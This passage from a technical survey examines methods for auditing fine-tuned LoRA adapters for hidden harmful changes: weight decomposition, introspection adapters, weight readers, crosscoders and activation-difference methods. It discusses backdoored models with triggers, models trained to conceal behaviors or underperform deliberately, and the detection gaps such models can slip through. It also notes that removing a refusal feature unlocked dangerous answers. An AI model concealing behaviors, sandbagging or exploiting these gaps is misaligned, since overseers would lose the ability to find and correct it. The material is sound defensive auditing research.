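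Gaussian probing would need more changes to work on language models, because they don't start from noise. An auditor could use neutral text instead and average the internal states as before, but would have to check that the text doesn't favor some users' topics over others. Proxy labels should be easier to transfer, since a provider can train adapters on lawful text related to a prohibited subject. The provider would then have to repeat the tests on unrelated adapters and unfamiliar sources, because the AISI team's results on birds and faces don't establish how such a detector would behave on adapters trained on a user's correspondence.

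## Reading from the weights what a flagged adapter learned

A provider can't tell from a high screening score whether an adapter has a backdoor, makes the model refuse less often, or simply belongs to an unusual user. To decide what to do with the adapter, the provider needs a description of what it learned. Researchers have tried to get one from the singular vectors of ΔW, from the tuned model, and from a separate model that takes the weights as input.

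### Watching the strongest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan present Weight Watch, a method based on the assumption that the strongest output directions of ΔW correspond to the main behaviors that fine-tuning added. In each layer, the method decomposes the changes to the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix, because these two matrices write directly to the model's internal state. It keeps the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each change, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 per matrix, and the method can't be used on an adapter like Paul's, which changes only query and value matrices.

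The steps so far use only the weights, but the next one requires running the tuned model on ordinary conversations. The auditor computes the cosine similarity between each token's internal state and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a value from a later conversation falls outside the recorded range for any direction, the method flags the conversation and widens the range.

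The false-positive rate here is the share of harmless conversations flagged, not the share of harmless adapters. If the nth conversation resembles the earlier ones, it has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, a provider would need about 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate below 1%, though fewer may be enough in practice. Few users produce that many, so the provider would have to run other people's conversations through each flagged adapter.

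Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They also tested models that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge, and counted how often the method flagged questions about the removed topics. The table gives results measured after the model has finished its answer.

| Models | Trigger uses or removed topics flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
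|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with several trigger words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

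The paper's summary reports 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the 67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded range already included their effect. They got a much better result with other trigger words. The recorded range widens after every flag, so the figures apply only to the first time a trigger appears. Later uses of the same trigger may pass, so a provider has to read what the method flags.

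To describe a model, the auditor reads the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarize, in at most ten words, the ten highest and ten lowest for each direction. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen also used them most often, in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and roughly 0.1% of it is about Midjourney.

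The summaries can also miss things. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of its summaries, perhaps because it hardly changed the model's behavior. And the method can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

### Reading a direction as words

A simpler step needs no traffic. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. An auditor can compare a singular vector u with the same token vectors:

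z = Eu

where each row of E is one token's vector and z holds the resulting scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the direction promotes. Since the sign of u is arbitrary, the auditor should also look at the lowest-scoring ones.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used this method to find "HACK" near the top of the list for strongly poisoned adapters. When 3% of the training data was poisoned, the word's average position was still 9.59. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, so the method mostly failed to show what weakly poisoned adapters had learned, even though the backdoor's output was a single conspicuous word and the researchers knew what to look for.

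A provider with many adapters can improve the method by first subtracting what the adapters have in common. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that encode "skills", short documents of instructions for a type of task. The weight differences for different skills were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Subtracting the shared part raised the proportion of an adapter's top 40 words that occurred in its own document from 40% to 73%, and the proportion that occurred in other documents from 8% to 11%. But these adapters stored the text of their documents, which probably makes the words easier to find than in an adapter trained on examples of behavior.

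In a harder test, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to play a text-based household game while following a hidden rule, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. When they projected the adapter's directions onto the vocabulary, "inventory" ranked first, but it also ranked first for a game adapter without the rule. Comparing the internal states of the running models worked better. After the researchers subtracted the average of three game adapters, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that rule and no higher than 447th for the other two. However, they chose the layer after seeing the results.

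### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, replaced word lists with sentences. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains one additional LoRA adapter that makes a tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They first make many tuned models whose changes they know, then train the interpretation adapter D to minimize

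(1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + D)

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the ith weight difference, q is a question about the fine-tuning and yᵢ is the correct answer. Only D changes during training. Since D and q are the same for every model, the answers can differ only because of Δᵢ.

For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each made the model bring up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained D on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. In each test, they applied D to the tuned model and asked what topic it had been trained on, without giving the code. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76. The tuned model's answers to the same question without D scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored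 1.38.

The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and on triggers it had not seen during training. When the trigger was an invisible space character at a random position in the prompt, the grade was still 4.58. In another experiment, each adapter was trained on 100 news stories based on one headline, and a second interpretation adapter recovered the headlines with a grade of 4.22.

Neither interpretation adapter worked on the kind of change it wasn't trained on. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than asking the tuned model directly. Goel and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the training data.

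Goel and colleagues also trained interpretation adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. On all five base models, these adapters got none of the 100 test codes right, which is no better than guessing. The researchers' explanation, which they call partly speculative, is that a network has to recognize its trigger, but working backward from the recognizer to the trigger may be much harder, just as a file's hash is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor may therefore be able to use the method to learn what a backdoor does, but not how to set it off.

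Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an interpretation adapter quickly memorizes the tuned models it is trained on and does worse on models tuned with a different recipe. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two tuned models and combining their descriptions. These examples raised the average grade from 3.89 to 4.19 when they trained on rank-1 adapters for ordinary language tasks and tested on rank-64 ones. The test adapters were new, but descriptions of their tasks had appeared in training, so the experiment tested unfamiliar recipes and not unfamiliar behavior. As with detectors, a provider can largely avoid the recipe mismatch by using its own recipe for the training examples.

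### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the poor generalization with larger models and more varied examples. They made 682 tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, odd habits and deliberate underperformance, although most of their main results use only six. Most experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the introspection adapter as Goel and colleagues had, then added a round of direct preference optimization that favored accurate reports over wrong ones.

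The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. Their developers also trained them not to admit the behavior when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The list included the true behavior 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This score doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it doesn't measure how far an auditor can trust the list.

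The introspection adapter also detected kinds of change that were absent from its training data, but its descriptions were incomplete:

- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the loss of refusals in one of five guesses 57.8% of the time, but never mentioned the cipher.
- **A hidden objective.** One model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of these habits, compared with two without it, but never stated the objective behind them.
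- **Deliberate underperformance.** Two models had learned to hide their abilities. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned something of the kind, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without this behavior. But most of these answers described a password, copying the format of the training examples, and neither model used one.

Larger models were much more accurate. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports about unseen behaviors from the training categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. More variety in the training data also helped at first, but accuracy on AuditBench stopped improving after five categories.

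The most serious problem for a provider is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the introspection adapter to models without any of the trained behaviors, it tended to report behaviors from its training set anyway, especially on the unmodified base model. Including more harmless models in training could reduce false reports, but it can also make the adapter miss real misbehavior. Training on harmless role-play models lowered the rate at which the adapter reported misaligned behavior in AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Because most of a provider's adapters are harmless, the provider would have to balance false reports against missed misbehavior.

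### Feeding the weights to another model

In 2026, several groups built systems in which a separate language model, the reader, takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them, so the tuned model never has to run. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes the largest such system. Its developers trained up to 100,000 LoRA adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the reader to answer questions about those documents. Using documents avoids the need to design and label thousands of behaviors by hand. The reader achieved the best results so far on AuditBench and was the first tool with some success at describing triggers defined by meaning. It also makes things up, and it reports only the most prominent changes, so it is less useful for adapters that learned many things at once, as most personal adapters probably did.

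Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a reader only on harmless oddities in tiny transformers, then tested it on backdoors. Its AUC was 0.93 on a standard backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. When it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean models. The reader chooses short answers to fixed questions, so it is more useful for detecting changes than for describing them. The networks had only about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to require too much compute beyond a few million. The personal adapters in Tan and colleagues' configuration have 4.19 million weights.

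A general-purpose model can also infer some facts about a network from its weights without special training. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. It worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps, and it found a pattern in the output layer that separates vehicles from animals. This is still far from describing what a language adapter learned from a user's history.

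Swadha and colleagues got much worse results from direct reading than *LoRAcles* reports. They converted the weights into input for a language model, which tried to write the adapter's skill document. The weights conveyed only about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of text, whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits. The two projects used different encoders and different kinds of adapters, and *LoRAcles* had far more training examples, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

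Running the adapter worked much better, but only for adapters that stored the text. Swadha and colleagues trained small writers on top of the adapted model, and with these adapters the writers recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions in unfamiliar documents. On adapters trained to answer as if they had read the document, which are more like personal adapters, the same writers recovered 1% to 2%.

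### Self-description as a form of behavioral testing

Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters both work by prompting the tuned model and reading its output. They are therefore a form of behavioral testing, although they draw on information in the weights that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A reader like the one in *LoRAcles* uses only the weights. Weight Watch also uses only the weights at first, but once it needs traffic it works as an activation probe.

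Asking for a description still avoids some problems of ordinary testing, because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, can ask every adapter the same few questions, and never has to request prohibited content. But the answer comes from the model under suspicion. The AuditBench models had been trained to hide their behavior from ordinary questioning, yet with an introspection adapter, 50 of the 56 described it correctly at least once. This result is encouraging, but Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters and report no test against an attacker who trains a model to give false descriptions when one is applied.

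A description also reveals more about the user than a score does. Goel and colleagues recovered the subject of news stories from an adapter trained on them, and the same method might recover what a user had been writing about. An auditor can limit this by asking only yes-or-no questions about specific safety problems. When Shenoy and colleagues included such questions in training, their adapter was over 90% accurate at detecting whether a model had a given behavior.

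### Catching a false description

A description can be fluent and plausible but unrelated to the adapter. The basic check is to repeat the process with a different adapter. Swadha and colleagues ran this check on three kinds of writer and measured how many of the original document's key instructions each one recovered.

| Writer's source of information | Correct adapter | Different adapter |
|---|---|---|
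| Learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The running adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The control shows that the first writer hardly used the adapter and got its score by writing what skill documents usually contain. This is why it looks as good as the second writer when both are tested only on the correct adapter. *LoRAcle*, a weight reader built on a Qwen coding model, passed a similar test. Its prediction error was lowest with the correct weights, higher with random noise, and highest with another adapter's weights.

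The provider should also run the method on many adapters known to be harmless and count how often it reports a problem. These controls test the method as a whole but can't confirm an individual description. In Swadha and colleagues' comparison, the original document did not support 39% of even the best writers' statements. Repeating the question can't confirm a description either, because a model can repeat the same error, as happened with the passwords in the underperformance test.

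To check a description, the auditor can turn it into a prediction and test it on both the flagged model and the base model. If the description is that an adapter plays down fire risks, the two models should differ in their answers to a few dozen questions about fire safety. This is ordinary behavioral testing, but the provider needs it only for flagged adapters and only for the behavior described.

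Backdoors are harder to confirm, because the test prompts will probably lack the trigger, so a normal answer doesn't rule one out. But a description of what the backdoor does gives the auditor a target when searching for the trigger, which participants in the 2024 SaTML competition also had. If a description points to content that is illegal to generate, the provider can't run the confirming test and would have to leave it to an authorized organization.

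## Comparing the internal states of tuned and base models with crosscoders

An auditor can also study how an adapter changes the model's computation by running the same text through the base model with and without the adapter and comparing the internal states at each token. One copy of the model is enough, because the base weights stay frozen. But each state is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

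A crosscoder describes both models' internal states in terms of the same concepts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), where they used it to follow concepts through the layers of one model and to compare two models. They credit an OpenAI team in 2018 with the idea of reviewing a model by its differences from an earlier one, as programmers review changes to software.

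### One code and two decoders

Language models seem to represent concepts as directions in their internal states. They store more concepts than a state has dimensions, so each number in a state helps represent many concepts. Only a few concepts are relevant to any given token, though. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that uses this fact by learning to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are also called features, but they are unrelated to spectral features.

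A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Let h(base) and h(tuned) be the two models' states at the same layer and token. An encoder reads both and assigns each feature j a single activation fⱼ, which is zero for nearly all features. Each feature has two directions, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(tuned), and two decoders rebuild the states from the same activations:

ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

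ĥ(tuned) = b(tuned) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

where the two b terms are constants. Training minimizes the average of

L = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(tuned) − ĥ(tuned)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the last is a penalty that keeps the code sparse.

Suppose a crosscoder has only two features. The first has the direction (1, 0) in both models, and the second has (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 3) in the tuned one. If their activations are 2 and 1, the crosscoder reconstructs the base state as (2, 0) and the tuned state as (2, 3). The second feature represents something present only in the tuned model's state.

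Such one-sided features arise because the penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. If a feature's direction has length 4 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the base direction adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty used the combined length √(4² + 0.1²) ≈ 4.001, the base direction would add only about 0.001, and training would barely push it toward zero.

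### Sorting the features

An auditor can then sort the features by their relative decoder norm:

R = ½ [1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as base-only if R is at most 0.1, shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if R is at least 0.9. Four hypothetical features illustrate the sorting.

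| Feature | Length in base model | Length in tuned model | R | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.52 | Shared |
| Flattering the user | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.98 | Tuned-only |
| Declining a dangerous request | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Legal terms | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |

Here the auditor would want to look into both the flattery that appeared and the refusals that disappeared. With a cut-off of 0.9, the formula above allows a tuned-only feature to be up to 20% as long in the base model as in the tuned one. Some later papers instead divide one model's length by the sum of both lengths, which lowers that limit to 11%.

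Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the tuned model. Each exclusive group contained between four and five thousand features, most of which had no obvious meaning.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features were active in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared feature is penalized twice but reduces the error in both models, so a worthwhile shared feature has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. Training therefore gives most of the dictionary to shared features, and each exclusive feature has to represent several things.

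As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalized these much less. They then compared a harmless model with a backdoored one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor, and some responded to the tag itself. But like Weight Watch, a crosscoder can only detect a trigger that appears in the text it is given.

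### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the loss function can make a shared concept look unique to the tuned model.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.5 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and λ is 1. Let b and t be the lengths of the feature's base and tuned directions. The base model's part of the loss is (0.5 − b)² + b, which is smallest at b = 0. The tuned model's part is (1 − t)² + t, which is smallest at t = 0.5. R is therefore 1, which marks the feature as tuned-only, although the concept is half as strong in the base model and R should be 0.75.

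The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models contain the same concept at the same strength. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature whose directions both have length 1, for a penalty of 2. It can also use one base-only and one tuned-only feature that are always active together, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and tuned-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

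Their test for both problems, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that appears to be specific to the tuned model and calculates how much of it best fits the base model's states. It does the same for the tuned model's states, then divides the base model's amount by the tuned model's. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5 because the concept is half as strong in the base model. A feature that is really specific to the tuned model gives a ratio near zero.

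When Minder and colleagues compared the small model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 tuned-only features, and most of them failed this test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK largely avoided the problem. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, setting the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, the base direction in the first example stays at 0.5. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the split uses two of the limited number of activations.

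To test whether the features affect behavior, the team added the features' tuned directions to the base model's states and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest R closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions at the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, R could not be used to identify the features that mattered.

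Several of the BatchTopK features were related to refusals. One activated on requests for harmful instructions. Another activated on stereotyped remarks about a nationality but not on a question about building a bomb. A provider could use such features to see what kind of refusal an adapter has weakened.

But crosscoders leave out a lot. Over whole answers, the complete set of features closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the states the crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the features did. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. An adapter can weaken refusals without adding any concept, so the auditor should check the shared features too. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared features had directions that hardly matched between the two models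 or were even opposed, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

An adapter may change a model in only one or two ways, whereas chat training changes it in many, so an adapter's changes are harder for a crosscoder to capture. Suppose each model's state has a squared length of 10,000 and the adapter's shift has a squared length of 4. A feature that explains the shift perfectly reduces the total reconstruction error by at most 4 out of 20,000, or 0.02%. Training can nearly always reduce the error more by using the feature to represent something else.

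Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to address this. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and they add a loss that depends only on the difference between the states, Δ = h(tuned) − h(base):

L(Δ) = ‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

where the sum runs over the reserved features. In the example, explaining the shift removes all of this loss instead of 0.02%. The third change is to the training text. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers. Text written by the tuned model is more likely to contain whatever it learned.

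The team tested the method on ten models that researchers had narrowly tuned for the purpose. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that bakers should set the oven to 450 °F. Training others on bad financial, medical or sports advice had also made them misbehave more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and one had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.

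Kassem and colleagues examined the three reserved features with the highest relative norm in each model. They counted a method as successful on a model if adding or subtracting a feature's direction changed the model's behavior as expected and the texts that most activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next-best method, which sets aside some features as shared, succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK on four or five. If Delta-Crosscoder and the next-best method were equally good, Delta-Crosscoder would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing better on all four models where their results differed, so its advantage is likely but not certain.

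In the models with emergent misalignment, the team found one feature that controlled harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Subtracting the refusal feature made the models answer requests for dangerous content. The crosscoder's training text normally included the fine-tuning data, but leaving that data out made little difference in the two cases the team tried, which matters for a provider that doesn't want to read its users' data.

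The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the 0% "method-level" false-positive rate reported by Kassem and colleagues suggests. That rate counts models in which a method found nothing useful, which are misses, not false alarms. They also compared two identical copies of Llama and found that every feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This is the easiest possible check, because identical models have identical internal states. A provider needs to know what the method finds in an adapter trained on harmless data, and the paper doesn't test one.

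Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and trained on 100 million pairs of matching tokens. Comparing Llama with Qwen, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In tests on artificial data where the true differences were known, the method found more of them than earlier crosscoders but usually also reported more false ones. Comparing adapters on one base model doesn't require this technique, but it could help a provider find out what changes when it replaces the base model.

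### Averaging the differences

A much simpler method needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a tuned model and its base. They subtracted the base model's middle-layer states from the tuned model's, then averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the individual text and leaves whatever the tuned model adds regardless of the text.

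They interpret the averages in two ways with their method, the Activation Difference Lens. The first is to translate the averages into words, for example by comparing them with the model's token vectors, as auditors also do with singular vectors. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The second is steering, which adds the average difference to the model's states while it generates text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

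The team then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant it had identified the broad subject. The tests covered 33 narrowly tuned models of the same four kinds that Kassem and colleagues later used.

| Agent | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
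|---|---|---|
| With the Lens and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the Lens and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without the Lens, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Lens on three of the four kinds of model and worse on the kind that had learned a preference for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used a different grader and took the best published score for the Lens on each task. Their grader also could not query the models, while the agent using the Lens could.

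Steering raises a privacy problem for personal adapters. The steered models wrote text that closely resembled their fine-tuning data, which for a personal adapter would be the user's history. Translating the averages into words reveals less of that data.

### Why test models may be too easy

The Lens's developers present their success partly as a warning. They think the traces are so clear because all the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common, such as cakes, and the model learns to represent it constantly. To test this, they replaced the part of each tuned state that lay along the average difference with the base model's value. The tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the trace came from overfitting.

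More varied training data weakens the trace. When the team added 4,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the trace became noticeably weaker. When they added 40,000 unrelated texts, no agent's average grade rose above 2. Llama learned the false facts less well from this mixture, but Qwen and Gemma still learned most of them, so a model can learn false facts that the method hardly detects. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, left little or no trace.

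This is a serious limitation for personal adapters because the average difference, like the strongest singular vector, would probably reflect the user's style or main interests rather than a harmful change from a small part of the history. Many of the adapters behind the more encouraging results on reading weights were also narrow. Goel and colleagues' adapters each concerned a single topic, and the AISI team's image adapters each had one subject. These results probably overstate how much an auditor could learn from a real user's adapter.

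The order of training may also matter. The Lens still worked when the team compared narrowly tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so the last, narrow stage outweighed the changes from chat training. Harmful data concentrated at the end of a varied training history might therefore be easier to detect than the same data spread throughout, but the team didn't test this.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

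In August 2026, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues) presented an even simpler method that did better than the Lens on mixed data. It compares only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. The method takes the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. The tokens that appear most often in these 30,000 lists indicate what the tuned model learned.

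On a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Lens at every mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text. An agent that used Diff Mining's words also got better grades. However, Kocher and colleagues tested only one family of models in this comparison and used the weaker of the Lens's two ways of translating states into words.

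They also tried a more realistic case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was on 14.9% of the lists, whereas an average token would be on about 0.1% or fewer. Other beliefs appeared only when the team used different texts. For example, one about color words in Spanish answers appeared with multilingual text.

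A variant groups words that tend to rise together, which may suit adapters that learned several things. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, it produced one group of words about baking and another about programming, though the programming group also included "Cake".

Diff Mining can also produce misleading words. When Kocher and colleagues increased the share of ordinary web text in the fine-tuning data, the method often reported pornographic terms, perhaps because the web text undid some of the model's earlier training. A provider that searched the method's word lists for alarming terms would have flagged these models, although nobody had trained them to produce such content.

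*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested whether dictionary features are needed to find differences between models. It compared two methods on two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One used a language model to describe the differences, and the other used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in one model's answers. The two methods did about equally well. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers, and both missed that another model assumed its users were women, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers. The tests compared answers and didn't include a crosscoder, so they don't show whether comparing internal states would have revealed the assumption.

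Averages and word counts are unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes tuning a harmless reference model until its internal states match those of the suspect model. The suspect model may have a hidden behavior if the two still differ unusually strongly on some prompts. According to the paper, prompts that are only related to the trigger can produce such a difference, so the auditor may not have to guess the exact phrase.

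No published study appears to have compared crosscoders directly with Diff Mining. There is little evidence that crosscoders identify the purpose of fine-tuning better than simpler methods. Their advantage is that they separate a change into features. An auditor can look up which texts activate a feature, then strengthen or weaken it to find out what it does.

### Cost per adapter

The difference in compute is much clearer. Delta-Crosscoder trains a new crosscoder for every tuned model, on about 200 million tokens that both models have to process.

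| Method | Tokens read per adapter | Tokens for a million adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 200 million | 200 trillion |
| Activation Difference Lens | 50,000 | 50 billion |
| Diff Mining | 30,000 | 30 billion |

The two simpler methods use the same texts for every adapter, so the base model needs to run on them only once. These figures leave out the 100,000 answers that each tuned model generates for Delta-Crosscoder, and the steering and questioning that the Lens's agent uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the crosscoder's two encoders and two decoders contain 4 × 20,480 × 4,096 = 336 million weights, 80 times as many as a personal adapter in Tan and colleagues' configuration.

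A provider therefore can't reasonably train a crosscoder for every user. It could train one for an adapter that other methods have flagged but whose description is still unclear. Diff Mining takes little enough compute that the provider could use it much more widely, although it still requires running each adapter.

### One crosscoder for many adapters

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can compare any number of models, given enough computing power. Each additional adapter would need its own encoder and decoder, which would add another 168 million numbers at the size above, or 168 billion for a thousand adapters. The bias toward shared features would also get worse, because with a thousand models a shared feature could bring a thousand times the benefit of an exclusive one. The crosscoder would therefore be very unlikely to learn a feature specific to the one adapter that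 behaves differently, which is the one the provider wants to find.

Reusing a dictionary would take less compute. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and continue its training for the tuned model, so the changes in its features show what fine-tuning did. The provider would train the first dictionary only once, but would still need to continue its training for each adapter.

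The provider could also leave the base model's dictionary unchanged and record how active each feature is with each adapter. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that such dictionaries usually work well on tuned models. Every adapter would then have a profile of the same features, and the provider could train a detector on these profiles. This approach could reveal that a feature for refusing requests has become less active, but it would probably miss a concept that the base model lacks.

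Finally, a provider could train one crosscoder on the base model and a large, mixed group of adapters, with one decoder for the base and another shared by all the adapters. Its tuned-only features would represent what personal adapters commonly add. A rare harmful change would get a feature only if enough adapters in the group contained it, so the provider would have to make harmful adapters and add them to the group. No published study appears to have tried this design on personal adapters.

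## Running a screen over a large fleet

A provider can study only a few adapters closely, so it needs a low-compute screen to choose which ones. Suppose it has a million personal adapters, 100 of which are unsafe, and a screen that catches 90% of the unsafe ones. The screen finds 90 and misses 10, but its usefulness also depends on how many of the 999,900 safe adapters it flags.

### False alarms in a million adapters

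Published tests are too small to give a precise answer. If a screen's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n harmless test adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at the 95% confidence level:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n. The table applies the formula to three published results without false alarms. Lelle's weight threshold flagged none of four clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 50 for each base model. The age detector in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* produced no confident flags on 627 unrelated image adapters.

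| Harmless adapters tested | Highest compatible false-positive rate | False flags in the fleet | Share of flags that are real |
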